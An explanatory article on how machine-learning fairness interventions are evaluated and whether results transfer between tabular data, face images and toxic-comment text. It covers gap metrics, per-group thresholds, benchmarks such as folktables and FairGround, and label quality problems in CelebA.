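# Testing fairness methods on tables, face images and toxic-comment text: whether results transfer between them

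## What is measured when a fairness method is tested?

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine learning research that studies how automated decisions treat different social groups. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, to a category. A classifier can be right most of the time and still make far more errors about one group than another. Fairness methods, also called fairness interventions, try to reduce such differences by changing a classifier's data, training or outputs. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on these methods, counting only work that used tables of data.

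Most tests use tables about people, face photographs or online comments. These forms of input are called modalities, and many papers use only one. A company that screens comments for abuse may therefore pick a method because it did well on census records. How sensible that is depends on whether results transfer between modalities.

One dataset of each kind recurs in the literature. Adult holds 48,842 rows from the 1994 US census. Each row describes one person by 14 attributes, including age, sex and race, and the usual task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the dataset's history. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, which holds over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each, including gender, smiling and wavy hair. Jigsaw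 holds 1.8 million forum comments. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had people rate the comments for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also mark which identities the comment mentions.

For tables, images and text alike, a test needs an input *x*, a label *y* and a sensitive attribute *s* for every example. The label is the answer that the dataset treats as true. It is 1, or "positive", for a high income, a smile or a toxic comment, and 0 otherwise. The sensitive attribute is a recorded trait, such as sex or race, that divides the people or comments into groups. A group's base rate is the share of its examples whose true label is positive.

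The usual point of comparison is plain training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimization or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong predictions) over the *n* training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This formula does not include the sensitive attribute. If a group makes up one per cent of the training data, a model can get most of that group wrong and the average will hardly change.

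### The gaps and the worst group

Write Ŷ for the classifier's prediction, Y for the true label and S for the sensitive attribute, and call the two groups A and B. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often the classifier gives each group a positive prediction:

$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = |P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=A) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=B)|$$

True labels play no part in it, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two objections on that ground. A lender could close the gap by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages match. And where base rates differ, even a classifier that makes no mistakes at all has a gap. Their alternative compares only people whose true label is positive. In their lending example, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting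 the loan whichever group they belong to. The equal opportunity gap is thus a difference in true positive rates:

$$\Delta_{\text{EOpp}} = |P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, S=A) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, S=B)|$$

Equalized odds is stricter and asks for equal false positive rates as well, that is, equal rates of positive predictions among people whose true label is negative. Its gap therefore has two components, one for each value of the label:

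$$\Delta_y = |P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, S=A) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, S=B)|, \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Papers combine the two into one number in different ways. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) takes the larger, while *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) adds them. When there are more than two groups, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) reports the largest difference between any two groups.

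A different tradition looks at levels and ignores differences. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group *g* where the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} P(\hat Y = Y \mid G=g)$$

What a fairness test measures depends on what counts as a group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes groups defined by attribute alone, by label alone, or by attribute and label together.

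An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and a positive prediction means that a person is selected for something desirable, such as a loan.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label positive | 400 | 200 | |
| Positives correctly selected | 320 | 140 | |
| Negatives wrongly selected | 60 | 40 | |
| Selection rate | 38% | 18% | 20 points |
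| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Accuracy | 86% | 90% | 4 points |

For this classifier, the demographic parity gap is 20 points and the equal opportunity gap is 10. The equalized odds gap is 10 points by Cruz and Hardt's convention and 15 by Chuang and Mroueh's. B is worse served by selection rate and true positive rate, but A is worse served by accuracy, because 800 of B's 1,000 members are actually negative and the classifier handles negatives well. A perfect classifier would select 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, so the demographic parity gap would still be 20 points.

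Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. When they are defined by attribute alone, the worst group is A, at 86 per cent. When they are defined by both attribute and label, accuracy is 80 per cent for A's positives, 90 for A's negatives, 70 for B's positives and 95 for B's negatives, so the worst group is B's positives. This finer division is common in work on spurious correlations, which are links between attribute and label that are present in the training data but absent at test time. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where they trained a model on CelebA to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Plain training reached 94.8 per cent accuracy on average but 41.1 per cent on the worst of the four groups.

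An equal opportunity gap of 10 points also means something rather different on each of the three datasets, even though the formula is the same. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a positive label that people want, such as a loan. On Jigsaw, a positive prediction marks a comment as toxic, so the true positive rate measures how much abuse the classifier catches. The harm of silencing harmless comments about a group is reflected in the false positive rate instead. On CelebA, it is hard to call either label an advantage, because nobody gains or loses by having wavy hair detected.

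Some papers compute the gap on the model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, and others on the yes-or-no decisions that follow from a cut-off, which affects any comparison between them. Chuang and Mroueh give an example in which the scores are misleading. A model gives 60 per cent of one group a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, while everyone in the other group scores 0.6. The average scores are equal, so the gap is zero, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model selects 60 per cent of the first group and all of the second.

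Sample size also matters. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a single measured gap gives false alarms in small groups, because chance alone can produce large differences. In the invented example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point equal opportunity gap runs from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 points. With a tenth as many people, the interval would include zero.

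### Three places to intervene

Researchers sort fairness interventions by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. Of the 341 publications Hort and colleagues collected, 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once.

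Reweighting is a simple case of pre-processing. Suppose the training data matches the example above, with 400 positives in A and 200 in B. If each positive in B counts 1.5 times in the loss and each positive in A counts 0.75 times, both groups contribute the equivalent of 300 positives. Suitable weights on the negatives restore each group's total to 1,000. In the weighted data, knowing someone's group no longer helps to predict the label. The model then trains in the ordinary way.

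For in-processing, a common choice is gap regularization, which adds the measured gap to the training loss as a penalty. Chuang and Mroueh write it, for a model *f*, as

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)] + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{DP}}(f)$$

where the gap is the difference in average scores, since training by small steps needs a quantity that varies smoothly. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and the gap. At zero the formula reduces to plain training.

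Post-processing adjusts a model's decisions without changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues set a per-group threshold, meaning a separate score cut-off for each group, after training. In the example, lowering B's cut-off until 80 per cent of its positives clear it would close the equal opportunity gap. Equalized odds is harder to meet this way because two rates have to match at once, which may require some random decisions near the cut-off. The method takes little compute and works with any model that produces scores, but whoever applies it must know each person's group when the decision is made. A bank may have that on file, while a system that receives only a photograph or a comment would have to infer it.

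### The accuracy-fairness curve

Most of these methods have an adjustable parameter, such as λ, and each setting yields a different classifier. When the classifiers are plotted with accuracy on the vertical axis and the gap on the horizontal, the points for one method trace a curve. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, define the frontier as the set of models that cannot be improved in accuracy or fairness without getting worse in the other. With limited data, researchers can only approximate it. Papers still report these accuracy-gap plots. For example, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shows one, along with all three gaps averaged over 120 prediction tasks from US survey data.

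Why does a smaller gap usually cost accuracy? Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, set out the reasoning for an ideal classifier that knows the true probability η(x, s) of a positive label. Without any constraint, its best rule is to predict positive whenever that probability is at least one half. If the gap may not exceed a tolerance δ, the best rule becomes

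$$\hat Y = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \eta(x,s) \ge \tfrac12 + t_s(\delta)$$

The shift *t* moves the cut-off up for one group and down for the other. Someone with a 45 per cent chance of a positive label may now get a positive prediction, which will be wrong 55 per cent of the time. How steeply accuracy falls depends on the data, the choice of gap and the tolerance. Two datasets can therefore have different curves even when the method is ideal on both, so a method that loses more accuracy on faces than on tables has not necessarily performed worse on faces.

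One point per method on this plot is not enough to rank the methods. If one method reaches 86 per cent accuracy with an 8-point gap and another reaches 84 per cent with a 3-point gap, neither is better on both measures. But at a stronger fairness setting, the first might reach 85 per cent with a 3-point gap, which would beat the second. Cruz and Hardt identify two errors that have confused such comparisons. Researchers have compared methods that close the gap completely with methods that close it only partly. They have also compared methods built on different underlying models, so an apparent gain in fairness may come from a better model rather than from the intervention. Cruz and Hardt propose a remedy they call unprocessing, in which they take a model produced by a fairness method and reset its per-group thresholds for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the underlying model is without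 the fairness constraint. They can then post-process every model to the same gap and compare their accuracy. They did this on tables and left images and text for later work.

The curve also doesn't show who is made worse off when the gap narrows. If lowering B's cut-off in the example adds 20 true positives and 24 false positives, the equal opportunity gap falls to zero and overall accuracy falls from 88 to 87.8 per cent. If raising A's cut-off instead removes 40 true positives and 24 false positives, the gap also falls to zero, and accuracy falls to 87.2 per cent. The two points nearly coincide on the plot, but the first change gives loans to 20 more qualified people in B, while the second denies them to 40 qualified people in A and helps nobody in B. The second change is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off, and its extreme case is a classifier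 that closes every gap by rejecting everyone.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) guards against this with a no-harm condition, which requires that no group have a higher expected loss than under plain training. The paper uses each group's accuracy to check the condition. The change to A fails because A's accuracy drops from 86 to 84.4 per cent. The change that helped B's qualified applicants also fails, because B's accuracy drops from 90 to 89.6 per cent. The condition protects a group's overall accuracy, which may not be what the group cares about most.

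Comparisons across modalities need one more step because the starting gaps differ so much. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of in-processing methods, divides each result by that of plain training, so plain training always sits at 1.0 on both axes. Many datasets can then share one plot, but the same scaled value can represent gaps of very different sizes. Plain training left a demographic parity gap between men and women of about 52 points for predicting attractiveness on CelebA, 17 on Adult and 8 for the gender attribute on Jigsaw. A scaled gap of 0.5 therefore represents about 26 points on CelebA and 4 on Jigsaw.

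### What it means for a result to transfer

A finding transfers if a conclusion from one modality holds on another. That conclusion could be at least three things. The most modest is that a method helps, meaning that it narrows the gap relative to plain training with an acceptable loss of accuracy. A stronger one is that a method ranks first among its rivals. The third is that a tuning recipe works, such as a rule for choosing λ or for when to stop training.

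One of these results can transfer without the others. A method may narrow the gap on tables, faces and comments but outperform other methods on only one of them. Han and colleagues report something close to this for HSIC, a method that penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute. It did best overall and was particularly effective on tables, but did less well on images. The ranking of methods may also stay the same across modalities even if the best method is no better than plain training. And a stopping rule like the one Han and colleagues use, which ends training once the step size falls below a set value, could carry over to a new modality even if the ranking did not.

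The claims also need different evidence. To show that a method helps on comments, a researcher needs to compare it with a well-tuned plain model on the same comments. To show that it ranks first, the researcher also needs to compare it with every serious rival at the same gap, after tuning each method with the same effort. A tuning recipe needs to be compared with other ways of tuning the same method, and few benchmarks that rank methods are designed for that.

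## How are fairness methods tested on tabular data, and what has been found?

In a table such as Adult, the sensitive attribute is usually a column, so a researcher can give each person's group to any method that needs it. In the copy of Adult that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used for *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women have a high income. A model trained on this data tends to favour men. Deleting the sex column hardly helps, because the model can use other columns that correlate with sex.

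### The case against Adult

Fairness researchers began using Adult in 2009, and by 2021 it had appeared in more than 300 of their papers. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding and colleagues traced the rows to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households, and rebuilt the dataset from the original records. Their copy has 49,531 rows and gives each person's income in dollars, whereas Adult records only whether it exceeds $50,000, so they could check how much the results depend on that cut-off.

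Fairness results on the Adult dataset depend heavily on its income threshold of $50,000. The median income in 1994 was $26,000. About 76 per cent of people earned less than $50,000, as did 88 per cent of Black people and 89 per cent of women, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted columns, was 85 per cent accurate overall but 92.7 per cent accurate for women and 91.4 per cent for Black people. Models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an odd dataset for studying the problem.

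Ding and colleagues then moved the cut-off for a high income in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000, keeping the people, columns and methods the same. At each step they trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, and applied three interventions. These were an in-processing method called exponentiated gradient, per-group thresholds, and learning fair representations (LFR), a pre-processing method that re-encodes the columns to hide group membership. Closing the demographic parity gap reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. When exponentiated gradient enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At the top of the range, there were so few high earners that the confidence intervals were too wide to compare the methods on equal opportunity.

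The replacement, folktables, is a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census dataset. Its five standard tasks are to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, has public health insurance, lived at the same address a year ago, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, the tasks range from about 620,000 to 3.2 million rows. They also differ in difficulty. Gradient boosting beats a constant guess by about 22 points of accuracy on employment but by only 2 on change of address.

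Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of five years in each state and Puerto Rico, so researchers can test whether a result holds across very similar tables. Results often differ between states. On the income task, LFR cut the demographic parity gap by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Per-group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by close to five in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in the state it was trained on could violate it in another. Results were steadier over time. Models adjusted on 2014 data kept roughly the same gap through 2018, although their accuracy declined.

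### Reweighing and equalized odds post-processing

Kamiran and Calders proposed reweighing in 2012. Each training example's weight depends only on the person's group *a* and label *y*:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1.

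In the invented example, each group has 1,000 people, with 400 positives in A and 200 in B. Half of the people are in A and 30 per cent of all people are positive, so if being positive were independent of group, A's positives would make up 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent of the total. They actually make up 20 per cent, so their weight is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. B's positives make up only 10 per cent, so their weight is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. Likewise, the negatives get weights of about 1.17 in A and 0.875 in B. On Adult, with the shares Chen and colleagues give, each high-earning woman would count a little over twice and each high-earning man about 0.8 times.

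Reweighing puts no constraint on the predictions themselves. If the other columns still lead the model to score the groups differently, a gap remains.

Equalized odds post-processing starts with a finished model and its scores. For each group separately, it tries every cut-off and records the false positive rate and true positive rate that result. Plotted against each other, these pairs form the group's ROC curve. The method then looks for a pair of rates that both groups can reach, and among those it picks the pair with the lowest expected loss:

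$$\gamma_0\,\ell(1,0)\,p_0 + (1-\gamma_1)\,\ell(0,1)\,p_1$$

Here γ₀ is the shared false positive rate, γ₁ is the shared true positive rate, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of people with negative and positive labels. The two ℓ terms are the losses for a false positive and a false negative. If the two losses are equal, the expression reduces to the overall error rate.

Matching both rates may require randomization. Suppose A's cut-off stays fixed, giving a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Lowering B's cut-off until its true positive rate is also 80 per cent gives B a false positive rate of 8 per cent, which is still not equal to A's. Suppose also that B's original, strict cut-off gives true and false positive rates of 70 and 5 per cent, and a much laxer one gives 90 and 15 per cent. The method can accept everyone in B above the strict cut-off, reject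 everyone below the lax one, and flip a coin for those in between. B's rates are then halfway between the two, at 80 and 10 per cent, the same as A's.

With the coin, B has 80 false positives, compared with 64 under the single cut-off, and two people in B with the same score can get different answers. Overall accuracy is 87 per cent, compared with 88 before any intervention. Anyone willing to tolerate a 2-point gap could skip the coin and keep the single cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt built a version of the method that accepts any tolerance and finds the best rates for each group by linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under constraints.

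### Comparing many methods at once

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, found that many fairness measures correlate strongly with one another. They also found that fairness algorithms were sensitive to how the data was split into training and test sets, and took this as a sign that the interventions might be more brittle than people had thought. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, try to reduce this instability by combining fairness methods with ensembles, which pool the predictions of several models.

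Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by repeating every experiment 50 times, each with a new random split. They count seventeen methods because they ran three of their twelve in several settings. They tested these with seven kinds of model on eight tasks from five tables. The tables were Adult, COMPAS (criminal records from Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending), German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and MEPS, a US survey of medical spending.

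The fairness methods significantly improved fairness in 46 per cent of cases, ranging from 24 to 59 per cent across four fairness measures. Predictive performance fell significantly in 53 per cent of cases, and both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of cases. No method was best in every case, and the most successful one was best in only 30 per cent.

Chen and colleagues judged trade-offs between fairness and performance against a crude baseline that replaces a random share of the original model's predictions with the most common label. As that share grows, the gap between groups shrinks because more people get the same prediction, but performance also falls. A fairness method is hardly worth using unless it offers a better trade-off than this baseline.

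These results are discouraging, but two features of the design make it risky to generalize from them. The simpler base models ran on default settings, and four of the eight tasks come from two small datasets, German Credit (1,000 rows) and COMPAS (about 6,000). Cruz and Hardt left both datasets out of their own study. They cite measurement bias and leaked labels in COMPAS, and coding faults in German Credit that make it impossible to recover a person's sex.

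### Per-group thresholds against everything else

*Retiring Adult* ends with a conjecture that no method would beat per-group thresholds on the folktables tasks if the thresholds were applied to the best available plain model. Cruz and Hardt tested this on all five tasks and on MEPS, training more than 11,000 models in total. For each task, they combined four kinds of base model with five pre- and in-processing methods where the software allowed, which gave 20 combinations including the plain models. They trained each combination 50 times with different settings. The sensitive attribute was race, with either two or four groups.

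After unprocessing every model, they picked the single most accurate one and adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of equalized odds gap in turn. The resulting curve matched or beat every other model on every task, within 95 per cent confidence intervals. The pre-processing methods did poorly. LFR could reach small gaps, but only by losing a lot of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient did better, though it took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

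On three of the five folktables tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt think the method helped by producing more accurate scores.

Chen and colleagues included equalized odds post-processing among their seventeen methods and found no clear advantage for it. Two features of their comparison help reconcile the two results. First, the standard software for equalized odds post-processing aims for exact equality, while many of the other methods don't, which is one of the mismatches Cruz and Hardt warned about. Second, Chen and colleagues scored every method on four fairness measures, including demographic parity, which equalized odds post-processing doesn't target.

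There is a theoretical reason to expect adjusting thresholds to work well on tables. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best possible way of equalizing error rates. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) estimated an upper limit on the accuracy that any classifier could reach at a given gap between groups. On Adult and COMPAS, one in-processing and one post-processing method came very close to that limit. The study trained and tested on the same full dataset to mimic unlimited data, so ordinary users should expect to fall further short. Still, the result suggests that new methods have little left to gain on these two tables.

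Missing data lowers the highest accuracy that any method can reach while treating groups equally. Wang and colleagues erased 10 per cent of the entries for men in the Adult dataset and up to 70 per cent of those for women, then filled the gaps with each column's most common value. The attainable accuracy fell because any method now had to equalize its treatment of men and women despite being able to predict outcomes well only for men.

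### When the output or the labels change

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) showed how much the best-performing method depends on how the problem is set up. They tested ten methods with neural networks, including Cruz and Hardt's thresholds, and varied the fairness measure, the definition of the groups, and whether the output was a yes-or-no decision or a score.

On the public insurance task, Defrance and colleagues found that thresholds did very well when judged on decisions. One strict setting required the rate of positive decisions in each group to stay within 10 per cent of the average, checked separately for sex, age and race. Thresholds met it with 77.5 per cent accuracy, against 78.8 per cent for a plain model. The only other method to meet it, exponentiated gradient, had 49.6 per cent accuracy. To judge scores, they measured how often the model ranks a random positive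 above a random negative. Thresholds managed this about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for the plain model, while a penalty designed for scores lost nothing. An organization that hands scores to a human caseworker therefore shouldn't rely on a ranking of methods based on yes-or-no decisions.

Defrance and colleagues also questioned the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Most tests measure accuracy against the same kind of labels that the model learned from. If those labels are biased, a method that corrects the bias will look inaccurate. SchoolPerformance, a table of 856 students, has two sets of labels: human judges' guesses about how each student would do, and the actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses. As the gap between groups narrowed, the models became less accurate when tested against more guesses, which is the usual trade-off,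 but more accurate when tested against the actual results. Methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the actual results.

This striking reversal rests on one small table, and the actual school results may carry some bias of their own. The finding matters most where the label is somebody's judgement. It may not hold for the census tasks, whose labels are survey answers about things like income and employment. Defrance and colleagues see no label bias of this kind in them.

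### FairGround: 44 tables

The studies above share a small pool of tables. To widen it, *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (Hirzel and Feffer, 2023) provides easy access to 20 datasets, and *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a collection of 44. FairGround's datasets range from 118 rows to over 3.2 million, and nearly 60 per cent come from the United States. Combining each dataset with its available sensitive attributes gives 136 scenarios. Simson and colleagues ran seven fairness methods and a plain baseline on each scenario with five random splits, training 5,440 models in all.

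Many of the interventions had almost no effect, with a large share of results changing by no more than 0.01 in either direction. LFR, adversarial debiasing and a grid-search method often ranked well, but their rankings varied by scenario and none was consistently best. LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second model that infers the group from the classifier's predictions, often improved fairness but greatly reduced accuracy.

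Simson and colleagues also examined which properties of a table predict how well a method will work. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict each method's results from the table's statistics. For every method, it mattered how easily the other columns reveal the sensitive attribute. Differences in base rates were important for some methods and negligible for others. For adversarial debiasing, the table's make-up, such as the proportion of yes-or-no and whole-number columns, mattered more.

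Simson and colleagues call these experiments illustrative. They used logistic regression as the base for pre- and post-processing, and they ranked the methods without bringing them to the same gap. All seven methods date from 2013 to 2019. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) note in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers often compare new methods with a small set that mostly dates from 2016 to 2019.

### When post-processing helps and when it harms

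*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one method, per-group thresholds from the widely used toolkit Fairlearn, in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, agricultural loans, health care and education. Two of the evaluations use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. Each evaluation included two or three models, for a total of 21 cases.

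Thresholds narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points and in 2 of the 3 where it started between 5 and 20 points. They widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points. Narla then examined the five cases where thresholds did not narrow a large gap, and each result reversed under one of two checks. The table shows some of the cases, with gaps in points.

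| Data and model | Before → after | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, logistic regression | 32.9 → 1.1 | |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 (groups of 30 or more) |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 (groups of 30 or more) |
| Student maths, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 (held-out thresholds) |
| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 → 3.1 | |

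The first check removes tiny groups. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap is the largest difference between any two groups, so one or two people could decide it. The second check sets the thresholds on rows the model hadn't seen. Narla had set them on the rows used to train the model. A random forest can fit those rows almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores on new people. The method worked once the thresholds were set on unseen rows.

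The count of 3 in 4 overstates the evidence of harm at small gaps. Two of the three cases come from the agricultural loans, where the groups are types of business, and the third is a rise of 0.1 points on consumer credit. None of the gaps ended above 3.1 points. On the agricultural loans, gradient boosting at first predicted default for about 2 per cent of businesses, and afterwards for 16 to 19 per cent, depending on the type of business. That increase alone makes a larger gap possible.

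A more serious problem in the consumer credit results was that the model predicted far too many defaults after the intervention. Gradient boosting originally flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The intervention brought that ratio close to 1, but the model now predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent. Some of that rise may come from a change of objective, since the original model used a standard cut-off, while the new thresholds maximized the average of accuracy on defaulters and accuracy on non-defaulters.

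### What carries over from one table to another

The best-supported finding is that per-group thresholds shrink a large gap between groups, if the groups are large enough to measure and the thresholds are set using suitable data. On the national income task in *Retiring Adult*, they cut the demographic parity gap between white and Black people from 17.7 points to 0.3, while accuracy fell from 81.7 to 79.2 per cent. LFR lost slightly more accuracy and still left a gap of 16.6 points. How much a method helps depends on the state, the income cut-off and how the groups are defined, so results on one table are a poor guide to results on another.

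Rankings are less dependable. LFR did badly in Cruz and Hardt's tests but often ranked well in FairGround. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a method that gives up a lot of accuracy to reach a small gap will score well on fairness but badly on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Adjusting thresholds has the strongest evidence for ranking first, but only for yes-or-no decisions, when fairness is measured by error-rate gaps and the base model is strong. When Defrance and colleagues tested outputs other than yes-or-no decisions, a different method ranked first.

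The simplest tuning method has held up best. It consists of training the most accurate model available without regard to fairness, then choosing each group's cut-off on rows the model hasn't seen. This worked on all six of Cruz and Hardt's datasets. It requires knowing each person's group at decision time and having model scores close to the best the data allows. Census tables record the group, and Ding and colleagues believe that well-tuned tree models already come close to the best possible scores on the folktables tasks.

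## How are fairness methods tested on face images, and what has been found?

The CelebA dataset contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Fairness studies usually use its "Male" label as the sensitive attribute and train a network to predict one of the other 39 labels, such as smiling, blond hair, wavy hair or attractive. Both labels come from somebody who looked at a photograph, whereas in a census table a person's group and often the label to be predicted come from survey answers.

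### What the CelebA labels record

CelebA's creators wrote that a professional labelling company had assigned the labels, but did not explain how. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, tested how well people agree on them. Two annotators separately labelled the same 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. They reached 95 per cent agreement on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about half the time on high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, as often as if they had guessed at random.

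CelebA also contains edited copies of many photographs, with changes to brightness or other features. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 such pairs. Both copies show the same face and should have the same labels, but the labels often differ.

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, sorted 26 of the attributes into three categories by looking at examples. They called six inconsistently labelled, because they often disagreed with the labels and couldn't tell positive examples from negative ones. They called another six gender-dependent, because the annotators seem to have applied different standards to men and women. For instance, men labelled "young" look much older than women with the same label. The other 14 are gender-independent, meaning that the standard looks the same for both genders, even if the attribute is more common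 in one, as earrings are.

| Label | Category | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000 photos) | Copies had different labels (of 5,068 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | gender-independent | 101 | 112 |
| Smiling | gender-independent | 141 | 196 |
| Wavy hair | inconsistently labelled | 299 | 441 |
| Attractive | gender-dependent | 377 | 482 |
| Male | (sensitive attribute) | 23 | 12 |

The group labels are thus much more reliable than the labels that models have to predict. In 441 pairs of duplicates, the two copies have different labels for wavy hair. A classifier that gives both copies the same answer must get one wrong in each of these pairs, so its accuracy on all the duplicated photographs can't exceed about 95.6 per cent.

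The dataset's labels can be poor even for attributes on which people easily agree. Wu and colleagues checked the 12 most consistent attributes against a consensus of two people. They judged 43 per cent of the "bald" labels and 57 per cent of the "goatee" labels to be wrong, but fewer than 1 per cent of the "not bald" and "no goatee" labels. Labels can also contradict each other, as when a photograph has both "no beard" and "goatee". According to *LogicNet* (2023), the makers of earlier face datasets did not account for such contradictions. The paper presents a cleaned version of CelebA. A further annotator checked 1,000 samples and found the new labels to be about 89 per cent consistent.

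### What a gap between two judgements means

Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that the "Male" label records perceived gender, since the annotators had only the photograph. The equal opportunity gap for wavy hair therefore takes the photographs that annotators labelled wavy-haired and compares how often the model agrees with that label for each perceived gender.

Suppose annotators called 100 women and 100 men wavy-haired, but 5 of the women and 25 of the men actually have straight hair. Measured against these labels, a classifier that identified wavy hair perfectly would have a true positive rate of 95 per cent for women and 75 per cent for men, a gap of 20 points. A classifier that had learned to copy the annotators' looser standard for men would have no gap. A fairness method that closed the gap would therefore train the model to reproduce the annotators' bias. Wu and colleagues' error rates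 combine men and women, so they don't show how large this effect is on CelebA.

For the students in SchoolPerformance, researchers could compare the human guesses with actual school results. Hair labels could in principle be improved too, with a clearer definition and more annotators. Attractiveness labels have no independent measure to check them against, so a gap in predicted attractiveness measures only how closely a model reproduces the annotators' taste for each gender.

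### Methods built for images

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared pairs of CelebA attributes and found that networks learn gender more readily than any other attribute they tested except glasses and hats. A network learning a harder attribute, such as arched eyebrows, can therefore use gender as a shortcut if the two are correlated in the training data. The methods below are meant to make that shortcut useless.

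**Domain-independent training** comes from *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019). A single network turns each image into a list of features, and each group then has its own final classifier, or head, that works from those features. During training, each head learns only from its own group. Within one group, gender is constant, so it can't help the head to guess the label. At test time the method adds up the heads' scores and picks the label with the highest total:

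$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{d} s(y,d,x)$$

Here *s(y, d, x)* is the score that the head for group *d* gives to label *y* for image *x*. Because the sum runs over all heads, classifying a new image does not require knowing its group.

The original test used CIFAR-10S, a set of small pictures of objects in which some kinds of object appear mostly in colour and others mostly in grey. Colour stands in for the sensitive attribute. On colour images, plain training reached 89.0 per cent accuracy and domain-independent training 92.4 per cent. A model trained only on grey images, which therefore had no colour shortcut to learn, reached 93.0 per cent. Resampling and adversarial training, which here is meant to hide the group in the network's features, did less well.

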